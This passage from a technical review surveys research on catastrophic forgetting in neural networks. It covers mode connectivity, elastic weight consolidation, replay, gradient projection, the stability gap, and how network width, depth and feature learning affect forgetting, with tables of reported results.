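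Ito and colleagues found that in wide networks with L layers, the averaged network's output is close to the sum of the two original outputs divided by 2^L. The averaged network therefore ranks the classes correctly but with little confidence, and its cross-entropy loss is high. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight of the average would undo the division. The result is the sum of the two weight vectors, a solution that combines both networks. It is far from both, because its distance from either network is the length of the other's weight vector.

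### Straight paths from a shared start

Two networks can also be linearly connected because they share part of their training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line between them.

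When the copies were trained separately from the start, only a small MNIST network passed this test, even though the copies had identical starting weights. For the larger networks, the error on the line between copies rose to the level of random guessing. A short period of shared training before the split removed this rise in error.

| Network | Shared training needed | Distance between finished copies, relative to the distance covered by a full training run |
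|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | More than half |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% | More than half |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% | About half |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | About a quarter |

Copies that are separated later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving each copy a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same. *Model Merging* (2026), a survey of methods for combining networks, still treats it as the standard finding that networks settle into one connected region early in training. For ImageNet, though, the percentages refer to test error. On the training examples, which define a solution set, copies of ResNet-50 had to be split later to be connected, and copies of Inception-v3 were not connected at any split point Frankle and colleagues tried.

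The last column shows that a low barrier is only weakly linked to a short distance. Every network on the line between the finished copies is accurate, yet training moved the copies far apart. Longer shared training brought them steadily closer, with no sudden change where the barrier disappeared. Copies without a barrier between them also disagreed on about as many test images as copies with one.

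So even for a single task, two training runs end close together only if they share most of their training. Having many solutions is not enough. A network that trains on task B after task A starts at its solution to A, whatever its width, and how close it stays depends on how far B's gradients move the weights.

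## Searches for one network that performs both tasks

A network that has solved task A and then trains only on task B usually forgets A, but a joint solution may still lie nearby, as in the three-weight model. To look for one, some researchers have changed the second stage of training so that it takes A into account. If the resulting network performs both tasks, a joint solution exists at the distance the weights moved during that stage. A failed search is inconclusive, because it may have missed a solution that exists.

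### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, a three-step method, and claimed that a solution to task B probably lies near the solution to task A.

1. Train the network on A in the ordinary way and record the final weights w_A.
2. Estimate how much each weight matters to A. The importance Fᵢ of weight i is the average, over A's inputs, of the squared derivative of log p(y|x) with respect to that weight. Here p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to label y, and the labels are random draws from those probabilities. The numbers Fᵢ form the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information.
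3. Train on B with an added penalty, using the loss

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w_A,ᵢ)²

The penalty holds each weight near its value after training on A, strongly for weights that matter to A and weakly for the rest, and λ sets the overall strength. Near a minimum, the Fisher information is equivalent to the matrix of the loss's curvatures. The penalty is therefore the curvature formula for forgetting, except that it keeps only the curvature along each individual weight and drops the terms for how weights act together.

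In the three-weight model, A's only input is (1, 0, 0), so the importances are 1, 0 and 0, and the penalty resists changes only to w₁. For any positive λ, training on B ends at (1, −0.75, 10), the nearest joint solution. A penalty that is equally strong for every weight does worse. With λ = 1 it leads to (0.82, −0.24, 10), where the output is 0.82 on A's example instead of 1, and 0.3 on B's instead of 0. Other values of λ only move the result along the line between A's solution and the point where plain training stops.

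This example is favourable to the penalty because A depends on a single weight. If the tasks swap places, training on the new A ends at (0.6, 0.8, 10), and the importances are 0.36, 0.64 and 0. The nearest joint solution lowers w₁ to 0 and raises w₂ to 1.25. These two changes cancel in A's output, but the diagonal has no term for such cancellations. The penalty therefore holds w₂ at 0.8, and no value of λ leads to a joint solution.

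### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested elastic weight consolidation on MNIST digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot A soon after it began training on B. With the uniform penalty, it kept more of A but could not learn B properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned B and kept A, and its error grew only modestly as more tasks followed.

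The failure of the uniform penalty suggests that the joint solution was some way from w_A, in directions that had little effect on task A. If it had been very close to w_A in Euclidean distance, the network should have been able to reach it under a uniform penalty. *Fishers for Free* (2025) repeated the comparison with an estimate of importance that takes less computation, and likewise reports that both the original estimate and the new one worked significantly better than a uniform penalty.

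Kirkpatrick and colleagues also asked whether the tasks used the same weights. They scaled each task's importances to sum to 1 and computed an overlap, which for diagonal matrices is the sum of √(Fᵢ Gᵢ), where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the scaled importances of weight i for the two tasks. The overlap is 0 if the tasks rely on entirely different weights and 1 if the scaled importances match. In the three-weight model, the importances are (1, 0, 0) and (0.36, 0.64, 0), so the overlap is 0.6.

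They measured this overlap in a network with six hidden layers of 100 units. When two tasks differed only in the shuffling of a central square of 8 by 8 pixels, the overlap was high in every layer. When the square was 26 by 26 pixels, almost the whole image, the overlap was much lower in the early layers but still high near the output. With the larger square, the network thus used largely separate weights in the early layers and shared the later ones, which is consistent with the two tasks having the same digit labels. The spare weights helped only because the tasks differed in a way that let the network separate them early.

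In the harder Atari experiment, an agent learned ten games in turn, returning to each several times. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with plain training, while the penalty allowed the agent to learn several games, though its total was still lower than ten separate networks would have scored. This was not strictly a search for one setting of the weights, because each layer had some scaling factors and constants specific to each game. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one.

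To find out why the method fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger in the weights the method rated unimportant did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the ratings were informative. But noise confined to weights rated as having no effect, which should have been harmless, did as much damage as the noise shaped by importance, so the method had overestimated how far the flat region extended.

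An importance of zero means only that a very small change to the weight does not affect the output. In the four-weight model of Schliserman and colleagues, u₁ has an importance of zero at A's solution, but moving it to 3 changes the output on A's example by 1, which is as large as the margin the task requires.

### Later tests of the penalty

Some of the shortfall may come from the method used to compute the importances. The original paper did not specify one, and Van de Ven (2025) compared five in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. He split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks each, gave every task its own output layer, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

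| Method | Split MNIST, final accuracy | Split CIFAR-10, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% |
| Exact importances | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| Exact importances from 500 examples | 98.9% | 84.6% |
| Squared gradients of whole batches | 99.1% | 83.4% |

The last method is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It adds up the gradients of a batch of examples and then squares the sum. If one example has a gradient of +1 for some weight and another has −1, the sum is zero, although the weight matters to both. The best penalty strength, λ, was orders of magnitude larger for this method than for the exact one, so a researcher who copied λ from another paper could easily get a poor result and blame the method instead of the setting.

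Even with good estimates, a quadratic penalty lets the weights change less and less as tasks accumulate. *NORACL* (2026) analyses a case in which the inputs of each task are random, so every task adds the same importance to every weight. After t tasks the penalty is t times as strong. With λ = 1, training on the next task then sets each weight to an average of its old value and the value that is best for the new task, and the new task's share of that average is 1/(t + 1), or a tenth after nine tasks. This share declines as a power law as long as the network's size is fixed. Tasks that depend on different weights would compete less.

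### Training on both tasks from the solution to A

A penalty only approximates A's loss, so if it fails, the cause might be the approximation rather than the landscape. Mirzadeh and colleagues removed this uncertainty in their study of linear mode connectivity by using A's data directly. They trained a network on A to reach w_A, then continued from w_A in two separate runs, one on B alone and one on A and B together. The second run reached a joint solution. They then measured the validation loss along straight lines between the three networks.

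Loss on task A stayed low along the line from w_A, the network trained on A, to the joint solution, and loss on task B stayed low along the line from the joint solution to the network trained on B alone. Loss on A rose along the direct line from w_A to the network trained on B alone. These results held for rotated digits and for CIFAR-100 split into groups of five classes, including for sequences of more than 20 tasks.

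These lines are the most direct evidence that the low-loss regions of two tasks overlap around a trained solution, but they do not show that the overlap is close in Euclidean distance. As described earlier, after five tasks the joint solution was further from w_A than the network that had forgotten A.

The researchers then compared each move with the 50 directions in which A's loss rises most steeply from w_A. With five passes through the data per task, the move towards the solution for B alone lay largely within these steep directions, while the move to the joint solution was nearly perpendicular to all of them. With 20 passes, neither move started out along a steep direction, yet training on B alone still caused forgetting, so the curvature must have changed along the way. Knowing the flat directions at w_A is therefore not enough to predict forgetting when the weights travel far, as the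 noise test on the Atari network also indicated.

### What breaks the connection

The result depends on where joint training starts. When Mirzadeh and colleagues started it from different random weights on CIFAR-100, a barrier in A's loss separated the joint solution from w_A. On MNIST, the loss stayed low along the line between them even with different starting weights. A task pair can therefore have joint solutions both in the region around w_A and beyond a barrier, so a joint solution found by training from scratch is weak evidence about what lies near w_A.

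The connection also depends on what the tasks have in common. In this test, task A was MNIST and task B was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. A barrier in B's loss between the joint solution and the solution for B alone grew as the researchers added more random noise to B's images or assigned random labels to more of them.

Whether a straight low-loss line leads to a joint solution depends on the content of the tasks. The dimension count from the theorems does not predict this, because it is the same for random labels as for sensible ones. Tasks can have something in common even when their images look different. Mirzadeh and colleagues also used this approach to train a network with 512 units per hidden layer on 50 shuffled-pixel tasks in sequence. The tasks had the same labels and differed only in pixel order.

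### An algorithm that uses the straight lines

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned the finding into a training method called mode connectivity SGD. For each new task, the method first trains on that task alone, starting from the current weights. It then searches for weights joined by low-loss straight lines to both the previous joint solution and the new task's solution, measuring the loss at several points on each line. It estimates the old tasks' loss from a small store of examples, one per class per task.

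The table gives average accuracy in percent after 20 tasks, with one pass through the data for nearly every task.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 in groups of five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating stored examples | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
| Stable training regime, no stored examples | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| Mode connectivity SGD | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint training | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

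The new method came within 4 to 8 points of joint training. It also used the stable regime's settings to find each task's own solution, so the fair comparison is probably with the second row. It beat that row by 3 to 12 points, but an unknown part of that gain comes from the stored examples rather than the lines.

*Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model* (2022) gives some evidence that training must enforce a low-loss connection between solutions. The loss on the first task varied widely along the lines between successive solutions, with both plain training and a method that replayed stored examples. When training penalised high loss on those lines, accuracy on the first task changed by only about 2 percentage points between the eleventh and twelfth solutions.

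### What a few stored examples can and cannot preserve

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the connection to w_A broke if joint training left out task A's examples of some classes. In practice a system rarely keeps all its old data, so the number of examples it needs matters. *Rehearsal revealed* examines the usual compromise, replay, in which every batch mixes new examples with a few stored old ones. It divides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet photograph collection, into tasks with different classes and uses one shared output layer. This is harder than using a separate output layer for each task, because the network must also distinguish between classes from different tasks.

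The researchers plotted the path of the weights on a plane and saw large steps towards the solution for B alone, then a bend and smaller steps along the edge of the region where the stored examples have a low loss. The size of the gradients explains the bend. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the output for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. A stored example with p = 0.99 contributes −0.01 and a new one with p = 0.01 contributes −0.99, so the new examples determine almost the whole update at first. A's loss rises until the gradients from the stored and new examples balance, and the weights then move along the boundary.

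In 100 runs on Mini-ImageNet, test loss on task A rose steadily, with no barrier, along the line from w_A to the network trained with replay, both after two tasks and after five. Two networks trained with different stored examples also had no barrier between them. The researchers concluded that replay keeps the weights in the region where training on A left them, or at its edge. But loss could also rise steadily on the way out of A's solution set, so whether the end point counts as a solution to A depends on the threshold.

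The end point had almost zero loss on the stored examples but lay on a steep slope of the loss for A's full training and test sets. This is unsurprising, since 100 stored examples impose far fewer equations than the thousands in the full task, and most parameter settings that fit the stored examples do not solve A. Replay finds a joint solution to B and the stored examples, which is easier to find but less useful than a joint solution to A and B.

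If the weights stop at the edge of the region, a few extra training steps on only the stored examples should move them inwards. The researchers tried this after each task and measured the average accuracy over five tasks.

| Dataset | Examples stored | Replay | Replay with extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 72.9% | 82.3% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46.7% | 47.4% |
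| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 25.7% | 29.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1,000 | 46.6% | 47.4% |

The gain on MNIST fits the explanation, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs. Storing more examples helped much more than the extra steps.

*Rehearsal revealed* also discusses GDumb, a rival method that discards the old network and trains a new one from scratch on only the stored examples. GDumb outperformed many methods that start from the old weights. The paper's proposed explanation is that the region shared by all tasks can only shrink as tasks accumulate, while training from scratch may find a joint solution elsewhere. If so, the neighbourhood of the first solution becomes a poor place to search after enough tasks, however many joint solutions exist in the whole space.

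### How far the weights travel

Many proofs about forgetting assume that the solutions to different tasks lie close together. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, tested this assumption on rotated digits with a network that had three hidden layers of 50 units. They trained it on five tasks in sequence, once with a learning rate of 0.01 and once with 0.00001, for the same number of passes over the data.

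| Learning rate | Average distance from an old task's solution | Average rise in the old task's loss | Error of the quadratic approximation to that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 2.26 | 1.55 |

The same network, trained on the same tasks, produced solutions about seven times further apart at the higher learning rate. Closeness therefore depended on the training settings, and the number of weights did not guarantee it. Training at the lower rate may also leave the later tasks less well learned. Even at the shorter distance, the quadratic approximation that elastic weight consolidation relies on was off by half the actual rise in loss.

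Lanzillotta and colleagues then compared methods that remove harmful directions from each update. Orthogonal gradient descent worked at the low learning rate but performed much like plain training at the high one, because the directions it had stored no longer described A's loss after the weights had moved. Gradient projection memory caused little forgetting at either rate. It stores the inputs that each layer received during the old tasks and allows only changes ΔW to that layer's weight matrix for which ΔW x = 0 for every stored input x. Each layer then passes the same output to the next on old examples, so the network's final output on them stays the same. The weights can move any distance without affecting A, provided the stored inputs cover everything that A needs.

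A joint solution can thus be far from w_A, and the researchers also found signs that the flat region grows with the size of the network. They moved the weights a distance r along a steep direction and along random ones, and compared the rises in loss. Beyond a certain distance, the loss rose no more along the steep direction than along the random ones, so the curvature at the solution was no longer a useful guide. That distance was similar across tasks and larger in bigger networks. This gives some support to the 2016 claim, because a larger network would give a second task more room before the approximation fails.

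Recent papers more often measure the distance between two networks trained from one checkpoint than the distance from an old solution to a joint one. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) compares two versions of a model that processes sound, images and text. Both were trained from the same checkpoint on the same sequence of datasets, one with plain training and the other with elastic weight consolidation. The relative distance between them was 0.28 in the part that processes sound, 0.085 in the image part and 0.033 in the text part. Yet on the line between them, the loss for matching images with sounds rose from 0.18 at the network trained with elastic weight consolidation to a peak of 6.13, so the two networks were not in the same low-loss region despite these short distances.

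*FreeMOCA* (2026) reports a more favourable result for malware classifiers. Straight low-loss lines often joined the solutions to consecutive tasks when training on each task started from the previous task's solution. The supporting argument assumes limited curvature and a small change from one task to the next, so it applies to similar tasks. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) likewise bounds the loss over all tasks by each task's own loss plus the squared distances between their solutions. Short distances are therefore sufficient for a joint solution, but gradient projection memory shows that they are not necessary.

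### The detour that training takes

Even when a straight low-loss line leads from w_A to a joint solution, gradient descent on the data of both tasks does not follow it. In the three-weight model, A's loss has no gradient at w_A, so the first steps depend only on B and lower w₁. A's gradient counteracts this only once A's error has grown. With small steps, the output on A's example falls from 1 to 0.86 and then returns to 1, whereas it stays at 1 along the straight line to the joint solution.

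De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found such temporary drops in real networks by testing them after every update, and called the effect the stability gap. It appeared with both replay and weight penalties, and grew when the tasks were less similar. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, showed that it persists even when the network trains on all the old data. They proposed changing the optimisation path instead of the loss, by removing from each update the part that conflicts with the old tasks. In their preregistered experiments, combining this with replay gave no clear and consistent benefit. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) finds the gap across five image benchmarks, mostly with optimisers that carry momentum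 between updates and so overshoot when the task changes.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared the route taken by training with the straight line between its endpoints for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent learned to balance a pole in three versions of the task, which differed in a random rotation of the numbers describing the pole's state. Although the agents kept training on all versions seen so far, all four learning algorithms temporarily lost performance on earlier versions after at least one switch to a new version.

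For two closely related algorithms, SAC and SAC-D, performance on the first version stayed close to its original level along the straight lines between successive solutions, but training did not follow these lines. For DQN and DDPG, performance dropped sharply along the lines as well as during training. The drop along the lines was smaller than the drop during training for DDPG, but not for DQN.

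## Experiments that widen the network and measure forgetting

The methods in the previous section change how a network trains on task B. A simpler way to test the 2016 claim is to keep the training the same and widen the network. If spare weights put a solution to B near the solution to A, a wider network's weights should move less and it should forget less. Researchers have run this test many times since 2020, mostly on small image datasets. The results depend heavily on how long the networks train and how much their features change.

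### Rotated digits and CIFAR-100

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained networks of increasing width on two sequences of tasks. The first had five tasks, made by rotating MNIST digits by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees, and used a network with two hidden layers of equal width. The second had 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each and used a ten-layer WideResNet, an image classifier whose width is controlled by a single multiplier. They trained every network for five passes through each task's data, chose the best training settings for each width, and averaged the results over five random starts.

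In the table, learning accuracy is the accuracy on each task just after training on it, and final accuracy is the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence. Average forgetting is the highest accuracy a task ever reached minus its accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over every task but the last. Accuracies are percentages, and forgetting is in percentage points.

| Network | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Final accuracy | Joint training |
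|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, 32 units per layer | 95.5 | 36.9 | 65.9 | 91.2 |
| Rotated digits, 128 units | 96.0 | 31.5 | 70.8 | 93.4 |
| Rotated digits, 512 units | 96.4 | 29.6 | 72.6 | 94.1 |
| Rotated digits, 2,048 units | 96.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100, standard width | 81.1 | 37.3 | 47.1 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 times as wide | 82.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 times as wide | 83.9 | 33.8 | 53.8 | 84.4 |
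| CIFAR-100, 8 times as wide | 87.5 | 29.4 | 59.7 | 84.8 |

Wider networks forgot less on both sequences and also learned each new task slightly better. Width improved final accuracy more than replaying a small store of old examples did. On the digits, a 32-unit network that replayed 125 stored examples reached 68.9 percent, while the widest network reached 75.2 percent without replay. Adding replay to the widest network raised its accuracy to 78.6 percent.

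But the widest digit network still ended 19 points below the same network after joint training. The gap was 25 points at 32 units, so multiplying the number of weights by about 220, to 5.8 million, closed only a quarter of it. A shortage of weights does not explain the rest. Five tasks of 60,000 images with ten outputs each give 3 million equations, so by the dimension count the widest network has more than enough weights. Joint training also shows that one setting of the weights can do well on all five tasks, but plain training on one task after another does not reach such a setting.

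### Why width might help

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that capacity alone cannot explain forgetting, and illustrate this with two models that can represent the same functions. In a small version, one model is linear, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the other is a two-layer network with output v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), which is also linear in its input. Task A has input (1, 0), task B has input (0, 1), and both labels are 1. Because the inputs are perpendicular, training the linear model on B after A changes only w₂ and leaves its output for A at 1.

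Suppose the two-layer network has solved A with v = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. Gradient descent on B raises u₂, but it also raises v, which A depends on. With small steps, training ends at v = 1.27 and u₂ = 0.79, and the output on A's example is then 1.27 instead of 1. The weights have moved a distance of 0.83, and the nearest solution to both tasks was only 0.86 from where they started. In a wider hidden layer, changes to the output weights can cancel each other out on A's examples. The paper's proof that forgetting is certain requires, among other conditions, that the hidden layer has no more units than A has examples.

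For larger networks, the argument begins with a single step of gradient descent on B with learning rate η, which changes A's loss by

−η ∇L_A(w̃) · ∇L_B(w)

where w̃ is a point between the old and the new weights. If the two gradients are perpendicular, A's loss does not change. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient of the first task's loss at its solution and the gradients of later tasks' losses at theirs, and found angles closer to 90 degrees in wider networks. This is only indirect evidence, because the formula needs both gradients at nearly the same weights. The effect probably also has a limit, since in lazy networks the angle settles at a fixed value as width grows, usually short of 90 degrees.

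The wider networks also had a larger share of gradient entries close to zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that learning a new task therefore changes fewer weights. But this share would also be larger if a gradient of similar length were spread over more weights.

Their last explanation is that wider networks stay closer to the first task's solution. The rise in A's loss is at most the distance the weights move times the steepest gradient of A's loss within that distance. For both kinds of network, the relative distance between the first task's solution and the solutions to later tasks was substantially smaller at greater width. This is the most direct test of the 2016 claim in these experiments, and the result fits it. But as the random-feature model showed, relative distance can shrink just because the weight vector gets longer, while the interference stays the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues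 considered this objection and noted that deeper networks also have more weights, yet did not stay closer to the first solution. This shows that extra weights do not always reduce relative distance, but it does not show that the smaller relative distance reduced forgetting.

### Depth, and where the extra weights go

If forgetting depended only on the number of spare weights, adding layers should reduce it as much as widening existing ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared networks with similar numbers of weights.

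| Sequence | Network | Weights | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 2 layers of 256 units | 269,000 | 31.4 |
| Rotated digits | 8 layers of 128 units | 217,000 | 35.4 |
| Rotated digits | 2 layers of 512 units | 670,000 | 29.6 |
| Rotated digits | 8 layers of 256 units | 664,000 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 layers, 4 times as wide | 1.69 million | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 layers, 2 times as wide | 1.61 million | 37.1 |
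| CIFAR-100 | 16 layers, 4 times as wide | 3.24 million | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 layers, 8 times as wide | 3.72 million | 29.4 |

The shallow, wide network forgot less in every matched pair, although all the networks on a given sequence reached accuracies within about two points of each other when trained jointly. On CIFAR-100, going from 10 to 16 layers at the same width almost doubled the number of weights and raised forgetting by 3 points.

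Forgetting also depended on which layer was widened. In a network with three hidden layers on the rotated digits, widening only the middle layer from 64 to 1,024 units tripled the number of weights and left forgetting at about 37 points. Widening only the first layer to 1,024 units lowered it to 29.8 points. Widening the other two layers as well more than tripled the number of weights, to 2.9 million, but lowered forgetting by only another 2 points.

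Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the effect of depth to larger gradients in the early layers. By the fifth digit task, the gradient at the first layer of an eight-layer network was almost three times as large as in a two-layer network. Larger gradients produce larger updates, so the next solution lies further from the previous one. Their formula gives only an upper limit on this effect, and the limit becomes very loose as layers are added. They offer this explanation as a possible mechanism, not a proof.

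### Training for longer

Two years earlier, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) that width had almost no effect on forgetting. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each, gave each task its own output layer, and trained three types of image classifier at several widths, with the number of weights varying about tenfold. Wider networks were more accurate on each task, but they lost nearly the same percentage of their first-task accuracy during the second task.

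Of the differences in set-up, training time probably matters most. Ramasesh and colleagues trained for 30 passes per task, enough to classify every training example correctly, and Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five. Wenger and colleagues tested the effect of training time with ten-layer WideResNets on sequences made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Forgetting fell as the networks widened with five passes per task, but not with 50, which was enough for high accuracy on each task. The relative distance between the starting and final weights also stayed large, even at widths beyond those in common use.

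On rotated digits, Wenger and colleagues reproduced the benefit of width with a simple two-layer network trained for five passes, and the relative distance approached zero. They did not report longer training for this network. Their results therefore show only that, after full training, width did not help the more realistic classifiers at the widths they could test.

The bound that Taheri and colleagues proved for lazy networks suggests why training time matters. Only one of its three terms shrinks with width, and that term also grows with the square of the number of training steps per task. Doubling the number of steps quadruples this term and doubles the other two. Bringing the quadrupled term back down takes 16 times as many hidden units.

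In one experiment, a network trained on six tasks in turn and reached near-zero training loss on each. Training for 4,000 steps per task instead of 2,000 gave a lower loss on the first task by the time the network moved on to the second. But that loss then rose faster during the later tasks and ended higher than with the shorter training.

These results contradict the idea that near-zero training loss protects an old task. The networks of Ramasesh and colleagues fitted every example of the first task before they began the second, and the larger networks forgot as much as the small ones despite having many more spare weights. Training the new task to near-zero loss increases forgetting if it moves the weights further from the old solution. A network that stops after five passes has moved less, so part of the benefit in the short experiments may come from stopping early. The long experiments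 are more relevant to claims about solution sets, because they are the only ones in which the networks clearly reach the solution set of each task.

### Widths up to 65,536

Guha and Lakshman (*On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, 2024) extended the short experiments to much wider networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on five rotations of each dataset, with five passes per task. The table shows average forgetting, in points, for digits and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

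| Hidden units | Rotated digits | Rotated clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 1,024 | 32.6 | 45.3 |
| 8,192 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

Guha and Lakshman describe the benefit of width as levelling off after one or two thousand units. The benefit per added unit does shrink from the start, but on the digits each doubling up to 32,768 units still reduced forgetting by roughly 1 point. Only the final doubling brought no gain, so the evidence for a plateau comes from very few measurements. On images of clothing, using 2,048 times as many hidden units reduced forgetting by only 1.4 points. On photographs of house numbers, width made little difference with one hidden layer and increased forgetting with two or three.

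The experiments also included WideResNets on two of the datasets. As the networks were widened from the standard width to 20 times that, forgetting fell from 43.8 to 40.1 points on house numbers and from 45.6 to 40.9 on traffic signs, though it rose at some steps in between.

To explain the trend, Guha and Lakshman assume that training on a new task changes each layer by a relative distance of at most c × W^(−β), where W is the width and c and β are positive constants that depend on the data. Under this assumption, they prove an upper bound on how much the network's outputs on an old task change. The bound is proportional to W^(−β), to the number of tasks learned since, and to a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Their measurements after the first two tasks fit β = 0.311 for digits and β = 0.12 for clothing. With these values, halving the bound requires a network about 9 times as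 wide for digits and about 320 times as wide for clothing.

The authors acknowledge that they have not proved the assumption. The bound also multiplies together the sizes of all the layers, which may grow with width, so it does not imply that forgetting would vanish in a wide enough network. The lazy theory, in which interference tends to a constant, fits a plateau better.

In the fitted curves, the relative distance between solutions to successive tasks fell about 11-fold on digits and 2.5-fold on clothing from the narrowest network to the widest. Forgetting fell by only 29 percent on digits and 3 percent on clothing.

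A network can forget much less if it is forced to use its spare units. In a separate experiment, Guha and Lakshman switched on a random 10 percent of the hidden units for each task and froze the rest, so that two tasks shared on average 1 percent of all units. On digits, with 16,384 units, this reduced forgetting from 27.9 points to 0.2. The network must be told which task each input belongs to so that the right units are switched on, which means it is not a single function that performs all the tasks. Still, the result shows that ordinary training fails to keep the tasks apart even when the network has plenty of units to do so.

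### Changing the amount of feature learning

Graldi and colleagues tried to explain why some researchers found a benefit from width and others did not. They propose that width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, and they tested this by controlling the amount of feature learning separately from the width.

They divide the network's output by γ₀√(N/64), where N is the width and γ₀ is a number they choose. A larger divisor makes the weights move further and the features change more. They also multiply the learning rate by the square of the divisor to keep the speed of learning about the same. Training is lazy when γ₀ is close to 0, and the network learns features at every width when γ₀ is 1. The divisor corresponds to 1/α in the one-weight model with output α(w² − 1), which was lazy for large α.

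Standard settings, including PyTorch's defaults, have no such divisor. A standard network of width N is therefore equivalent to one with γ₀ = √(64/N), which is 1 at width 64 and 0.125 at width 4,096. Widening a network in the usual way also reduces feature learning, so such an experiment cannot show which of the two changes reduced forgetting.

Graldi and colleagues separated the effects of width and feature learning by training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. Forgetting fell with width under the standard scaling, but not when γ₀, which controls the amount of feature learning, was fixed at 1. They then varied γ₀ and measured how much the network's internal activations on an old task's images changed during later training. Below a certain value of γ₀, these activations barely changed, forgetting was low and extra width reduced it further. Above that value,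 activation change and forgetting both rose sharply, and extra width no longer helped.

This transition may be sharp partly because of the learning rate. Graldi and colleagues note that multiplying the rate by γ₀² is the best choice for lazy networks but may make it too large for networks that learn features, and they leave the question open. The overall link between feature change and forgetting also appeared in a two-layer network on digits with shuffled pixels.

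For that two-layer network, they also derived equations for the limit of infinite width with feature learning, which the lazy theory does not cover. Solving the equations takes a lot of computation, so they used only 30 images. As the finite networks widened, their forgetting approached the predicted values. It fell towards the limit at low γ₀ and rose towards it at high γ₀, where wider networks therefore forgot slightly more.

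### The rate of forgetting

Graldi and colleagues combine the rate at which A's outputs change, given earlier, with A's current errors. Under the squared loss and very small training steps, A's loss then rises at the rate

dL_A/dt = − Σᵢ Σⱼ e_A,i K_ij e_B,j

Here e_A,i is the current error on example i of task A, meaning its label minus the network's output, e_B,j is the current error on example j of task B, and K_ij is the cross-task kernel entry for the two examples. For every pair of an example from A and one from B, the formula multiplies the two errors by their kernel entry, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. The loss on A falls if correcting B's errors also corrects A's, and rises if it makes them worse.

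The equation also shows that zero training loss on A protects it only during the first tiny step on B. At an exact solution to A, every e_A,i is zero, so the rate is zero. But that step changes A's outputs, so the errors on A are no longer zero. In the three-weight model introduced at the start, the rate begins at zero, peaks when half of B's error is gone, and returns to zero when B is solved.

### The best setting, and how it depends on the tasks

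A very lazy network forgets little but learns each task poorly. Graldi and colleagues found that more feature learning and more width both reduced test error when all the data were available at once. When the tasks came in sequence, the average error over all tasks was lowest at an intermediate level of feature learning, γ₀ ≈ 0.1, on CIFAR-10 and on shuffled digits. The best value was the same at every width, so a researcher can find it with a small network and reuse it in a large one. Above this value, extra width brought no improvement.

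Training time has a similar effect. Graldi and colleagues repeated the test of Wenger and colleagues with the standard scaling and found that longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and shrank the benefit of width. Each width had its own best training time. The results for depth are consistent with this pattern. In the usual scalings, deeper networks learn features more strongly. When the researchers removed this effect by dividing each layer's contribution by the square root of the number of layers, forgetting stayed roughly constant as the network got deeper.

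The best γ₀ shifts towards 1 as the tasks become more similar. With shuffled digits, when the tasks shared more pixels, the features changed less at any given γ₀, and forgetting rose sharply only at a higher γ₀. When the tasks are identical, full feature learning is best because there is nothing to forget.

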